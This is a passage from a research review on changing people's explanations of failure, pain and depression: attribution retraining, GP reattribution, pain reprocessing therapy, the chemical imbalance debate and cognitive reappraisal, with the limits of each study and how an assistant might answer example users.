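A few researchers have tried attribution retraining with people who are ill or in treatment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Attribution retraining group therapy for outpatients with major depression disorder*, enrolled 63 outpatients in Nanjing who had depression, generalised anxiety disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients attended eight weekly two-hour group sessions, and 54 completed them. Among the depressed patients who finished, the average depression score fell from 28 to about 3.

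But there was no control group, so nobody knows how much the participants would have improved without the treatment. People often seek treatment when they are at their worst, and may then improve without it. The results exclude the nine people who dropped out, including two who needed other treatment because of suicide risk. Group members also supported one another, talked about their upbringing and practised new behaviour, and any of these could have helped.

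One of the study's results suggests that something other than a change in explanations relieved the anxious patients' distress. Their average anxiety score fell from about 23 to 4, but their tendency to explain bad events by stable and global causes hardly changed. If such explanations had been keeping the patients ill, we would expect this tendency to have changed much more.

In *Adaptive Causal Thinking About Mobility Challenges*, Chipperfield, Hamm and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned only 36 older adults at a day hospital to watch a video or not. The video encouraged viewers to attribute their difficulty getting around to causes they could control instead of to old age. Two weeks later, those who had watched it blamed old age less, and their average helplessness score had fallen from 1.13 to 0.73. The comparison group's average fell from 1.42 to 1.26.

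The researchers report that the first decrease was statistically significant and the second was not. That doesn't show that the two decreases differed from each other, which is what matters in a trial. Old age also does make walking harder, so some of these patients may have replaced a true explanation with a more encouraging one.

### Does the changed explanation do the work?

People might feel or do better after retraining for reasons that have little to do with their new explanations. John Teasdale, who co-wrote the 1978 theory, tested this by having people who had just failed either experience a real success or remember past ones. Abramson and colleagues report that both made people less likely to blame themselves for the failure, about equally, but only the real success restored their performance. Abramson and colleagues suggest that the real success may have made people's explanations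 less global, though nobody had measured that.

The experiments with students also leave doubt about how the intervention works. Wilson and Linville computed dozens of correlations between students' reported expectations, moods and attitudes and their later performance, and no more were significant than chance would produce. Stanford SPARQ's *Boost Grades by Reframing Failures*, a summary of the study for practitioners, acknowledges that there was no direct evidence for the supposed process. In some later trials, students came to expect more of themselves or to see intelligence as something they could improve, but other trials found no such shift. Wilson and Linville use Nisbett and Wilson's view of self-knowledge to explain why questionnaires might miss the change. This explanation may be right, but it makes their theory harder to test.

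The most important evidence on depression comes from a trial by Neil Jacobson and colleagues (1996) that compared parts of cognitive therapy with the full treatment. They randomly assigned 150 depressed outpatients to one of three groups. The first received only behavioural activation, in which patients plan and carry out rewarding activities. The second also learned to question their everyday negative thoughts. The third received full cognitive therapy, which also works on deeper beliefs.

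Full cognitive therapy did no better than either of the shorter versions, at the end of treatment or six months later, even though the therapists favoured it. Behavioural activation also changed how patients explained events as much as the full therapy did. So people may revise a bleak explanation without anyone disputing it, perhaps because they become more active and some of what they do goes well. Or the explanation may become less bleak because the depression has lifted.

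Richard Longmore and Michael Worrell (2007) reviewed this trial and others like it in *Do We Need to Challenge Thoughts in Cognitive Behavior Therapy?* They found little evidence that techniques for challenging thoughts made therapy more effective, or that changes in thinking caused the improvement. Stefan Hofmann replied that they had confused the technique of challenging thoughts with the mechanism of changing them. A depressed man who goes to a party and enjoys it may stop believing that nobody likes him, and that change may be what helps him, even though his therapist never challenged the belief.

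The trial's size is another reason for caution. With about 50 patients in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation, so Jacobson and colleagues may have missed a smaller benefit from challenging thoughts. Still, the trial gives an assistant some reason to spend less effort persuading the student in example A that she isn't stupid, and more helping her prepare for the resit. Passing would give her better evidence of her ability than the assistant could.

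### Blaming what you did and blaming who you are

Dweck's retrained children still blamed themselves when they failed, but they blamed their effort rather than their ability. In 1979 the psychologist Ronnie Janoff-Bulman drew a more general distinction between blaming one's behaviour and blaming one's character. She argued that blaming behaviour could be useful, because people can behave differently next time.

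In her study of female students, the depressed students blamed their character more than the others did, but blamed their behaviour no more. This helps explain how depressed people can blame themselves for things they believe they can't control. The student in example A thinks that her stupidity caused her failure and that she can do nothing about being stupid.

Janoff-Bulman also surveyed rape crisis centres, which reported that survivors who blamed themselves mostly blamed something they had done, such as walking alone, and less often their character. She suggested that blaming their actions let survivors keep believing they could avoid being raped again.

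Later research has not supported the idea that blaming one's own behaviour protects people from distress. In studies of rape survivors, Patricia Frazier found that women who blamed their own behaviour were more distressed, while those who felt in control of their recovery were less distressed. These are correlations, so distress may have led to some of the self-blame. But they give no reason to encourage a survivor to look for something she could have done differently, which would also shift blame from the rapist to her. An assistant could instead talk with her about what she can control now.

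Attributing a failure to too little effort carries a milder version of the same risk. Abramson and colleagues expected this explanation to cause more guilt than others because people control their effort. The student in their example had studied endlessly, so telling him he hadn't tried hard enough could be especially cruel, since it would replace one painful explanation with another that he knows is false.

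### When the bleak explanation is true

Abramson and colleagues recommended changing people's explanations of failure only when those explanations are unrealistic. This was one of four kinds of help they proposed. The others were changing people's circumstances, for example by finding them a job, better housing, childcare or medical care; teaching them skills they lack; and helping them care less about goals they can't reach.

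Wilson and colleagues add that a student who lacks the ability for a course will gain little from a more hopeful explanation. It may even do him a disservice by keeping him longer in a course he is bound to fail. They think such students are rare at university, because admissions offices have already selected for ability. An assistant that talks to anyone about anything can't assume that its users have been selected in this way.

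If an assistant persuaded the man in example D to look for the cause in himself, the theory predicts that he would think less of himself, and the discrimination would continue. In one of the sample remarks that Abramson and colleagues offer therapists, the therapist does the opposite and tells a woman that the system has limited her opportunities and that she is not incompetent. The man already explains his situation in a similar way. He may need help making a complaint or finding another job.

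## What happens when clinicians dispute a patient's explanation of pain or depression?

In most of these experiments, people heard some facts or did an exercise and then drew their own conclusions. Doctors have instead told patients that their symptoms have a different cause from the one they believed, and researchers have measured whether those patients got better. One such programme, for unexplained symptoms in general, did not improve patients' health. Another, for back pain, left two thirds of the people assigned to it with little or no pain.

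### Reattribution in general practice

Many people see a doctor about pain, tiredness or bowel trouble for which nobody can find a physical cause. Doctors call these medically unexplained symptoms. In 1989 the psychiatrist David Goldberg and two colleagues described reattribution, a method that general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) could use to offer such patients a psychological explanation. It has four steps:

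1. The doctor asks about the symptoms, the patient's mood and troubles, and what the patient thinks is wrong, and carries out any necessary examination.
2. The doctor summarises the physical findings alongside the patient's troubles, and they discuss what to make of them.
3. The doctor explains how the troubles could produce the symptom. Worry might tense the muscles of the neck, for example, and tense muscles can cause headaches.
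4. They agree on follow-up or treatment.

Richard Morriss and colleagues tested the method in 16 practices in north-west England and published the results in 2007. They chose eight practices at random and gave the GPs there six hours of training. They then recruited 141 patients, most of them with pain, from the waiting rooms of all 16 practices and recorded their consultations.

Raters read the transcripts without knowing which doctors had been trained. They found a complete explanation linking the symptom to the patient's life in 31% of the trained doctors' consultations, compared with 3% of the others. The trained doctors also asked patients what they believed was wrong roughly twice as often.

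Three months later, these doctors' patients rated their overall health at 61 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for the other doctors' patients, a statistically significant difference. More of them had signs of an anxiety disorder (47% compared with 36%) and more were satisfied with their care (76% compared with 64%), but either difference could be due to chance. The trial was large enough to detect changes in how doctors talked, but perhaps too small to detect some changes in health.

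The patients' beliefs may not have changed much either. After three months, 41% of the trained doctors' patients thought their symptoms had an emotional cause, compared with 31% of the other patients, and this difference too could be due to chance. So the trial is better evidence about the effects of trying to change someone's explanation in a short consultation than about the effects of actually changing it.

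Hiske van Ravesteijn and two colleagues suggested in a letter published with the *Authors' reply* that patients might have reported worse health because they had opened up and admitted their problems, which could be a useful step. But a clinician's commentary, *Training practices in reattribution for medically unexplained symptoms*, warns that challenging people's view of themselves can affect their thoughts and emotions in unpredicted ways.

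The doctors liked the method. *General practitioners' views on reattribution for patients with medically unexplained symptoms* reports that trained doctors were more optimistic about their ability to help, and that the 12 interviewed felt more confident. Their patients' results didn't justify this optimism, so a helper's feeling that a conversation went well is poor evidence that it helped.

### Why patients resisted

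Sarah Peters and colleagues later interviewed patients from the trial. Many did not trust their doctor with the emotional side of their problems and had decided not to mention it. Some worried that a doctor who heard about their stress would stop looking for a disease. Patients of untrained doctors held back in the same way.

About a fifth of the patients in the trial had named stress as a cause before their doctor offered an explanation. These patients don't need persuading that stress matters, but they may need to know that their doctor will still take a new symptom seriously.

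Patients may also resist a clinician's explanation because it seems to blame them for their symptoms. In *The effectiveness of a training for patients with unexplained physical symptoms*, Zonneveld, van 't Spijker and colleagues (2009) note that cognitive behavioural therapy can help such patients but does not seem to attract them. They describe one exception, a therapy that treats distress as a consequence of the symptoms and does not address their cause. In specialist care 81% of patients accept it, although its results in general practice had been poor. They intended their own version to relieve patients of blame for their symptoms.

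A trial in the Basque Country compared reattribution with an approach that disputed patients' explanations even less. Some GPs learned reattribution, while others learned to approach sensitive subjects indirectly and to give what *Somatisation in primary care* describes as a physical and tangible explanation of the symptoms. According to *Education on medically unexplained symptoms*, both groups of patients improved over a year, but those who heard the physical explanation improved more on five of eight measures of quality of life, including pain and mental health.

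The comparison was slightly unfair because the reattribution training lasted three hours instead of the recommended eight. The trial also didn't test whether the physical explanation was true.

### Pain reprocessing therapy

People with chronic back pain usually think something is wrong with their back, but in about 85% of cases doctors can't find a definite cause there. Pain reprocessing therapy rests on the theory that the brain produces pain partly by predicting harm. If someone fears that a twinge means damage, the brain may turn a harmless sensation into pain. The pain then seems to confirm the damage, which makes the next twinge more frightening. On this theory, pain can outlast an injury by years, and a person who stops seeing it as a sign of damage may recover.

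Ashar, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Pain Reprocessing Therapy vs Placebo and Usual Care*, tested the treatment in a trial of 151 adults in Colorado who had had back pain for ten years on average. The first group had an hour with a doctor and then eight hours with a therapist over four weeks. The second group watched videos about how well placebos can work, then received an injection into the back from a sympathetic doctor who told them it was only salt water. The third group continued with their usual care.

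The doctor in the first group looked for evidence about each patient's own pain. Pain that spreads, or a history of several unexplained symptoms, suggests that the nervous system is involved. Twenty patients already had spinal scans, which all showed at least one abnormality, but the doctor judged that none of the abnormalities was causing the pain. Therapists then guided patients to pay attention to the pain while sitting still or making movements they feared, and to think of it as a false alarm. They also helped patients work on difficult emotions and self-compassion.

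| | Pain reprocessing therapy | Placebo injection | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 50 | 51 | 50 |
| Average pain before (0 to 10) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Average pain after treatment | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Average pain a year later | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Pain-free or nearly so after treatment | 66% | 20% | 10% |
| Pain-free or nearly so after five years | Over half | 26% | 36% |

Scimex's *Pain reprocessing therapy could help those with mild chronic back pain* reports the five-year figures. At five years, more than a third of the usual-care group had also largely recovered. Some may have improved on their own, and the researchers had given this group a workbook and access to a website about chronic pain after the first results.

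Psychological treatments for back pain rarely reduce the pain itself by this much, so the study needs repeating. Patients rated their own pain and knew which treatment they were getting, and one injection is a weak comparison for nine hours of expert attention. The patients were also well educated and active, with only low to moderate pain. Some of the researchers have a financial interest in such treatments. One founded a pain psychology centre, and another co-owns a company that sells books about mind-body conditions.

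Nobody has yet published a full-scale replication of Ashar's trial. Ashar told Behounek (2026), in *Pain Reprocessing Therapy Reduces Chronic Back Pain for Years, Study Finds*, that his team is running a second trial with a more varied group of patients and a better comparison. Michael Donnino and colleagues had promising results with a similar treatment in 2021, but only 11 people received it. *Exposure-based Interventions for Chronic Pain and Bodily Symptoms*, a report from a meeting of specialists, mentions pilot trials in migraine and fibromyalgia in which the treatment was practical and acceptable to patients. *Book of Posters* describes a Canadian pain clinic where 17 of 19 patients completed a group version, but the clinic had selected people who were ready to consider that their pain did not come from tissue damage.

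### Did the new explanation relieve the pain?

*Reattribution to Mind-Brain Processes and Recovery From Chronic Back Pain* (Ashar, Lumley and colleagues, 2023) examined how the patients' explanations changed. Before and after treatment, all the patients listed the three most important causes of their pain in their own words. At first they wrote causes such as "Gymnastics", "Bad posture" and "Pushing a car out of the snow 40 years ago", and only 10% of the causes had to do with stress, psychology or the brain. After treatment, this share was 51% in the group that received pain reprocessing therapy and 8% in the other two groups.

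Patients whose explanations changed more also tended to get more pain relief, but the link was weak. Among those who had the therapy, changes in explanation accounted for about 9% of the differences in pain relief. Some patients changed their explanation a great deal but were still in as much pain as before.

It is also unclear whether the change in belief or the pain relief came first. In the original trial, patients who became less convinced that pain means injury had less pain later, but patients whose pain had eased also became less convinced of this later. A person whose back stops hurting after ten years, with no treatment to the back itself, has good reason to doubt that it was damaged.

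Before treatment, people who blamed stress or their minds were in slightly more pain than the others. So believing that pain comes from the mind doesn't seem to protect people from it on its own. The therapy also teaches that the pain is harmless and reversible, which may matter more than what it teaches about the cause.

### Why the results differed

No trial has compared reattribution with pain reprocessing therapy, so any account of why one did better is partly guesswork. One difference was the patients. Morriss and colleagues approached people in waiting rooms who had come about many kinds of symptoms, and most of them saw their GP often. Ashar and colleagues advertised for volunteers with back pain. They excluded anyone whose leg hurt more than their back, which can be a sign of a trapped nerve, and anyone with severe mental illness or a compensation claim. Their treatment's explanation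 was therefore more likely to be true of their patients.

The amount of help differed even more. A consultation with a trained GP lasted about 13 minutes, and most consultations did not cover the whole method. Morriss and colleagues kept the training to six hours because few GPs will attend anything longer, as Morriss explains in *Reattribution for medically unexplained symptoms*. The back-pain patients had nine hours with specialists in the treatment.

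Those nine hours also let patients test the new explanation, whereas the GPs' patients mostly had to rely on what the doctor told them. Someone who believes that bending will injure her back can bend carefully, with a therapist present, and find that it doesn't. Her own experience then supports what the therapist told her.

The explanations may also have sounded different to patients. Someone who hears that her pain comes from emotional problems may think the doctor is calling her weak or saying that she imagines it. Ashar insists that all pain is real, whether it comes from an injury or from a sensitised brain. Describing pain as a false alarm doesn't blame the patient, and a false alarm is better news than a damaged spine.

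Trust probably helped as well. In interviews reported in *I don't have chronic back pain anymore* (Tankha, Lumley and colleagues, 2023), patients who had been through the therapy credited their relationship with the therapist, the therapist's belief in the treatment, and losing their fear of pain.

An assistant that reads a few lines about someone's backache and suggests that stress is the cause has more in common with the hurried GP. It could talk for nine hours if the person wanted, but it can't examine their back or watch them bend.

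### Testing the "chemical imbalance"

The speaker in example C says, "My depression is a chemical imbalance, so nothing I do matters." Many patients learned this explanation from a doctor. *Recovery from recurrent depression with mindfulness-based cognitive therapy and antidepressants* describes a patient, Annie, who took antidepressants because her doctor had told her she had less serotonin than other people. Serotonin is a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Other patients in the study, much like the speaker in example C, could not see how mindfulness would help if a chemical imbalance was causing their depression.

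*Effects of a chemical imbalance causal explanation on individuals' perceptions* (Kemp, Lickel and Deacon, 2014) tested how people are affected by believing that a chemical imbalance caused their depression. The participants were psychology students who were or had been depressed. The researchers swabbed each student's cheek for a "Rapid Depression Test" that supposedly measured brain chemicals, according to *What's wrong with believing in the chemical imbalance theory of depression?* (2014). The test was fake, and no real laboratory test can detect such an imbalance. The researchers told randomly chosen students that a chemical imbalance had caused their depression, and told the rest that their levels were normal.

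Students who believed they had an imbalance were more pessimistic about recovering and less confident that they could improve a bad mood. They also considered drugs more credible and effective than psychotherapy. They blamed themselves just as much as the other students did, though relieving blame is one of the main reasons for giving people a biological explanation. The study can't show which message caused these differences, because the comparison group's normal test result may have cheered them up. It also measured what the students expected, not whether they recovered.

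Erlend Kvaale, Nick Haslam and William Gottdiener (2013) combined 28 experiments on biological and genetic explanations of mental disorders. The explanations reduced blame by about a third of a standard deviation and increased pessimism about recovery by about a quarter. They also made people with mental disorders seem somewhat more dangerous, though that result may reflect publication bias. The experiments mostly asked people to judge somebody else, so a biological explanation may not make depressed people any kinder to themselves.

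The pessimism may come from the idea that the brain is broken. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Reimagining depression as an alarm bell rather than a broken brain*, people read about a fictional woman with depression. Compared with those who read that depression was a malfunction, those who read that it was a useful signal thought she had more control over it and a better chance of recovery. But people may judge their own depression differently.

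### Is the chemical claim false?

In *The serotonin theory of depression*, Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on serotonin levels in body fluids, on the receptors and transporter proteins that serotonin acts on, on genes, and on experiments that lower serotonin by depriving people of tryptophan, which the body needs to make it. They found no convincing evidence that low serotonin causes depression or accompanies it. They came close to saying that scientists have disproved the chemical imbalance theory, and an assistant might be tempted to say so in answer to example C.

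Other researchers objected. *A leaky umbrella has little value* argues that this conclusion is overstated and that the review reported data selectively and misinterpreted findings, especially from brain imaging and tryptophan experiments. *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?* criticizes the review for mixing different types of study and not making clear why it included some and left out others. One of the omitted studies had found an effect in people with major depression.

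The two sides disagree about whether serotonin plays any part in depression, but few researchers defend the simple story Annie heard, in which a patient is short of serotonin and a pill tops it up. Even so, "it's a myth" would be a poor reply to example C. That reply goes further than the evidence, because serotonin is not the only chemical in the brain and the critics think serotonin does matter. It could also frighten someone into giving up a drug that works. Doctors can know that a drug helps without knowing why, and stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms.

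The claim that nothing the speaker does matters is easier to answer, because the evidence against it is much stronger. *Where do "chemical imbalance" beliefs come from?* notes that psychotherapy and medication are about equally effective for most cases of depression. An assistant could reply: "Brain chemistry may well be part of this. But talking therapy helps about as much as medication for most people with depression, so what you do can matter." Nobody seems to have tested whether a reply like this makes people more hopeful.

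### Mistaking a physical illness for a psychological one

A doctor who wrongly blames the mind for a physical illness can do serious harm. Jon Stone and colleagues (2005) reviewed 27 studies of patients with symptoms such as paralysis or seizures that doctors had attributed to psychological causes. In studies from the 1950s, 29% of these patients later turned out to have a disease that explained their symptoms. In studies since the 1970s, the figure was about 4%. But most of these diagnoses came from specialists who had examined the patient, and an assistant that guesses from a few sentences would probably be wrong more often.

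When stress is wrongly blamed for a symptom, the mistake is also hard to correct. Once a patient and her doctor agree on stress as the cause, either may attribute new symptoms to it too. She may stop mentioning symptoms, and the doctor may stop ordering tests. If she objects that something is physically wrong, the doctor may unjustly dismiss her objection as another sign of stress.

Specialists who treat pain by changing beliefs take precautions against this. *Exposure-based Interventions for Chronic Pain and Bodily Symptoms* lists medical clearance as a safeguard and rules out the treatment for people with fractures, infections, cancer or acute symptoms that need urgent attention. An assistant can at least ask whether a doctor has looked into the symptom and whether anything has changed since. It should also recognise emergencies. Back pain with numbness around the groin or new trouble passing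 urine can mean that something is pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine, and the person needs to go to hospital at once.

Depression can have a physical cause too. An underactive thyroid can make people tired, slow and low, and a blood test can detect it. If the speaker in example C has never had that test, an assistant that talked them out of a bodily explanation might also discourage them from asking for the test.

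## When does reinterpreting a situation help, and when does it harm?

People can reinterpret a problem without changing their minds about its cause. The student in example A could still believe she lacks ability but decide that one exam matters less than she had thought. Psychologists call all such reinterpretation cognitive reappraisal, and they have good evidence that it makes people feel somewhat better for a while. They know much less about who benefits in the long run, and someone who eases a feeling this way may lose the motive to change whatever caused it.

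### Where reappraisal acts

In 1998 the psychologist James Gross set out the process model of emotion regulation, which sorts ways of managing an emotion by the point at which they act. Suppose the man in example D has a weekly meeting with the manager who discriminates against him. He could do something at five points:

1. Choose the situation. He stays away from the meeting.
2. Change the situation. He brings a colleague as a witness.
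3. Direct his attention. He concentrates on his notes while she talks.
4. Change his interpretation. He tells himself that her remarks are no measure of his work.
5. Change his response. He hides his anger, or goes for a run afterwards to calm down.

Reappraisal is the fourth strategy. *Emotion Regulation in Close Relationships* groups it with the first three because all four act while the emotion is still forming, whereas the fifth acts on a response that has already begun. But only the first two change the man's situation, so if he reappraises the manager's remarks, she will go on making them.

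Reappraisal takes several forms. *Resting State Cortico-Limbic Functional Connectivity and Dispositional Use of Emotion Regulation Strategies* distinguishes giving an event a new meaning from looking at it as an uninvolved observer would. *Integrating emotion regulation and emotional intelligence traditions* includes another form, in which people revise their view of how well they can cope.

### How much better people feel

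Thomas Webb, Eleanor Miles and Paschal Sheeran (2012) combined 306 experimental comparisons of the model's strategies. Changing an interpretation had an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations, which means the average person who does it feels better than about 64% of people who don't, compared with 50% if it had no effect.

| What people reinterpret | How the student in example A might do it | Average effect | Share of other people the average reappraiser feels better than |
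|---|---|---|---|
| The feeling | "It's normal to feel awful after failing" | 0.23 | 59% |
| The situation | "One exam won't decide my career" | 0.36 | 64% |
| Their viewpoint | She pictures the result as an outsider would see it | 0.45 | 67% |

These benefits are modest, and were measured largely in experiments where people looked at upsetting films or pictures and rated their feelings soon afterwards. *Applying a synergistic mindsets intervention to an esports context* reports that a later large study found effects of similar size: reappraisal reduced negative feelings by 0.39 standard deviations and increased positive ones by 0.59.

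Newer reviews of stress and of bodily reactions are less encouraging. *The efficacy of stress reappraisal interventions on stress responsivity* (2019) combined 36 samples and found an average effect of 0.15, which could be due to chance. The results varied widely. More than half the samples measured bodily reactions such as heart rate instead of feelings, which may partly explain the low average, because *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (2020) found that reappraisal has only small and uneven effects on heart rate and similar measures.

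Reappraisal also backfires for some people, which the averages don't show. In a review of its drawbacks, the psychologists Ford and Troy (2019) report that in some laboratory studies, between a third and a half of participants felt worse when they tried it than when they responded naturally. In a diary study, people tried to reappraise the most stressful events of their days, and nearly half rated their success below the middle of the scale.

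### When a feeling is useful

Fear keeps people away from danger, and anger can push them to confront someone who treats them badly. A person who calms these feelings may lose these benefits. Ford and Troy describe an economic game in which players who used reappraisal accepted more unfair offers, and a gambling task in which people who had reduced their fear took greater risks. They also cite research suggesting that people who play down a partner's aggression may be more likely to stay in an abusive relationship, as the speaker in example B might if her partner is dangerous.

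This reasoning suggests that reappraisal should help more with troubles a person can't change, such as a parent's terminal illness, than with troubles they can. *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation* (Troy, Shallcross and Mauss, 2013) tested this idea with 170 people. It measured how well each person could use reappraisal to reduce sadness while watching sad film clips, then compared this ability with their recent stress and level of depression. Greater reappraisal ability was associated with less depression among people whose stress was uncontrollable, but with more depression among people whose stress was controllable.

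The second group may have talked themselves out of solving their problems, but the researchers did not observe this. A link between ability and depression measured at one time also can't show which came first. And being good at reappraisal in a laboratory doesn't mean that someone uses it often, or uses it on the wrong problems.

*The Wisdom to Know the Difference* (Haines, Gleeson and colleagues) followed 74 young adults through an ordinary week. About ten times a day, they reported on a phone app how much they had reinterpreted what was happening and how much control they had over it. People with fewer symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress tended to reinterpret more when they had less control. How much people reinterpreted overall was unrelated to their well-being.

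The differences were tiny. When people felt clearly more in control than usual, those with few depressive symptoms reappraised about 1.3 points less on a 100-point scale, and those with many symptoms reappraised about one point more. Emily Willroth and colleagues, including Troy and Mauss, published their plan in advance and repeated the study in *Preregistered Direct Replication and Extension of “The Wisdom to Know the Difference”* (2025). They found no evidence that people are better off when they save reappraisal for what they can't control, and FORRT's database of replications lists the attempt as failed in its entry *The Wisdom to Know the Difference*.

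That failure doesn't directly contradict the 2013 result, which concerned people's ability rather than their daily habits. Still, it leaves the rule "reappraise only what you can't change" plausible but weakly supported.

### Reappraising an injustice

The man in example D is suffering from a real wrong that somebody could correct. He might sleep better if he took his manager's conduct less seriously, but he might also be less likely to complain. *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Ford, Feinberg and colleagues, 2018) studied a similar trade-off among 1,552 Hillary Clinton voters who were upset that Donald Trump had won.

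Across six samples, voters who reappraised more had taken, or planned to take, less political action, such as protesting, donating or contacting their representatives. The average correlation was about −0.2. In the one sample with a follow-up, voters' plans predicted their actions over the next two months well, but the link between reappraisal and later action was weaker and, in the main analysis, could have been due to chance.

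To find out whether reappraisal reduces action, the researchers ran two experiments with 600 people in all. They told a randomly chosen half to reinterpret a news film about Trump's first 100 days, for example by thinking that it would look like a blip in 20 years. The others watched and let themselves react. Those who reappraised felt less negative emotion, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Yet they planned about as much political action as the others, with a very slightly higher average in both experiments.

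Ford and colleagues argue that reappraisal did weaken the motive to act, because people who felt less upset planned to do less. They suggest that something else cancelled this out, such as annoyance at being told how to think, but they didn't measure annoyance. They also assigned who would reappraise but not how upset people felt, so those who felt calmer may have planned to do less because they already cared less about politics.

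An assistant that suggests a reinterpretation is more like the experimenters than like a voter who calms down unprompted. So the best evidence doesn't show that one suggestion would stop the man in example D from complaining. But that evidence doesn't rule out that months of daily soothing would, because nobody in these experiments reappraised for longer than the length of a short film.

Reappraisal may also harm people who face discrimination. Ford and Troy describe a study by Perez and Soto (2011) in which frequent reappraisal was associated with more depressive symptoms among Latino people in the United States who perceived a lot of racial oppression. It was associated with fewer symptoms among people who perceived little oppression and among those in Puerto Rico who belonged to the majority there.

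This finding doesn't fit the idea that reappraisal suits what people can't control, since a single person can do little about racial oppression. Oppression may leave few other believable interpretations, so people search for one in vain and brood. Or they may find one but feel untrue to themselves, because their anger was part of what they stood for. It may also be that people who are already depressed try more often to think differently. Because the study measured everything at the same time, we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

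Calming anger can also help. In *Emotion Regulation and Attitudes Toward Conflict in Colombia*, people trained in reappraisal had weaker negative emotions about violence by the FARC guerrillas and were more supportive of conciliatory statements. The man in example D could lose his job if he sends the manager a furious email, and he may make a better complaint once he has calmed down.

He can also choose which part of the situation to reappraise. If he thinks "Perhaps she didn't mean it", he is questioning whether she wronged him. He could instead think "Her opinion is no measure of my work" and still believe that she wronged him, which may protect his self-respect while he fights the wrong. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether this second kind of reappraisal keeps people motivated to act, but it at least doesn't require him to give up a true belief.

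How much weight his relief deserves depends on what he can still do. If he has complained, lost and can't afford to leave, feeling better may be most of what he can still get. If he hasn't complained yet, waiting could lose him the chance to bring a discrimination claim, because the time limit is often only months. An assistant could ask which situation he is in before offering a reinterpretation.

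### When someone else offers the reinterpretation

In most of these studies, people reinterpreted a situation for themselves. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, tested what happens when a listener does it for them. Eighty-nine people in Belgium watched a nine-and-a-half-minute film showing Nazi concentration camps, cruelty to animals at livestock markets, and girls who had been forced into prostitution. Each person then talked about it for five to ten minutes with a close friend, partner or sibling.

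While the film was running, the researchers randomly assigned each listener to show sympathy, offer a more positive view of the film, do both, or do neither. Two days later the participants watched the film again.

| What the listener did | Upset after the talk (1 to 10) | Upset after the second viewing (1 to 10) | Closeness to the listener after the talk (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforted and reframed | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
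| Comforted only | 7.6 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Reframed only | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Neither | 6.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

People whose listener reframed the film were less upset both right after the talk and two days later. Sympathy made people feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but they were more upset right afterwards than people who got no sympathy. By the second viewing, sympathy made no reliable difference.

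People who received sympathy still tended to rate the conversation as more helpful, though the difference could be due to chance. The rating covered whether the conversation had reduced their bad feelings and given them a new perspective, and sympathy had done neither. This is another reason to be wary of users' praise for an AI assistant.

In an earlier experiment that Nils and Rimé describe, Stephen Lepore and colleagues had people watch a distressing film and then talk to a supportive listener, talk to one who challenged their view, talk alone, or not talk. Only those whose listener challenged their view recovered better than those who did not talk.

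The reframing in the Belgian study was unusually easy to accept, so these results may be weaker evidence for questioning over comfort than they seem. The listeners added facts, for instance that the footage had helped to close the livestock markets and to convict Nazis at Nuremberg, without disputing anything the participant believed about the causes of the cruelty. The researchers had also told every listener who reframed, even those meant to stay emotionally neutral, to insist that the participant's feelings were normal and legitimate. The study therefore never tested reframing without any validation.

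Nils and Rimé's experiment used a film about strangers, so nobody had to hear that they had misunderstood their own marriage or failure. The researchers suggest that in real life comfort may work better at first and reframing later, because people are seldom ready to change their view just after a painful event. Their experiment doesn't show this, since the reframing began minutes after the film and worked at once.

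Some people resist a kinder interpretation when it is about themselves. In *You Can't Always Give What You Want* (2014), Denise Marigold and colleagues report from a series of studies that people with low self-esteem were less receptive than others to a friend's positive reframing, such as hearing that a failure was a chance to learn. They were about as receptive as others to support that treated their bad feelings as understandable. Someone who thinks badly of herself may take a cheerful reinterpretation as a sign that her friend hasn't grasped how bad things are.

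The student in example A calls herself stupid, so she may well have low self-esteem and resist a more positive view of her situation. She is less likely to resist an assistant that acknowledges her disappointment and asks about the exam.

### Can people with depression change an attribution when asked?

*The regulation of positive and negative emotions through instructed causal attributions* (Loeffler, Radke and colleagues, 2018) gives some reason to doubt that people who think badly of themselves resist other explanations because they can't imagine them. The researchers scanned the brains of 26 people with a history of depression, ten of whom were depressed at the time, and 26 people with no such history. Participants looked at photographs of sad faces and rated their own sadness from 1 to 8.

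In one condition, they imagined that the face belonged to someone close to them who was sad because of something they themselves had done. In another, they imagined that this person was sad for a reason unrelated to them. In the third, they just looked at the face.

| | Sad because of me | Sad for another reason | Simply looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a history of depression | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
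| People without one | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

On a questionnaire, people with a history of depression blamed themselves more for bad events in general than people without one. But when the researchers supplied an outside cause, sadness was lower than with self-blame in both groups, by 0.6 points in people with a history of depression and 0.9 points in the others. The study found no reliable difference between these reductions.

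Both groups were still sadder when they imagined an outside cause than when they simply looked, probably because they were imagining the sadness of someone they loved. The experiment therefore shows that blaming something else hurts less than blaming oneself, but not that imagining an outside cause relieves existing sadness.

Among people with a history of depression, the more severely depressed had more activity in a region at the front of the brain when they switched from self-blame to an outside cause. The researchers think these people had to work harder to get the same result. That is plausible, but brain activity alone can't establish effort, and 26 people is a small sample for finding such a link.

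Participants were also told to imagine an invented situation and its cause, and they had no evidence against that cause. The student in example A really did fail an exam. She may be able to imagine that she failed because she revised badly and still not believe it.

### The conditions for reframing

Reappraisal, or reinterpreting a situation, needs a believable alternative interpretation, and the most upsetting situations may not offer one. Ford and Troy cite experiments in which reappraisal worked less well the more intense the stress was. The researchers controlled the intensity, so this is fairly good evidence. Firefighters who often tried to reappraise intense stress in the laboratory were more at risk of post-traumatic symptoms after traumatic events, though that link doesn't show that reappraisal harmed them. *Strategy-situation fit as currently operationalized in daily life may not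 explain variance*, a preprint, questions whether people are better off in daily life when they match their strategy to how bad they feel, at least as researchers now measure that match.

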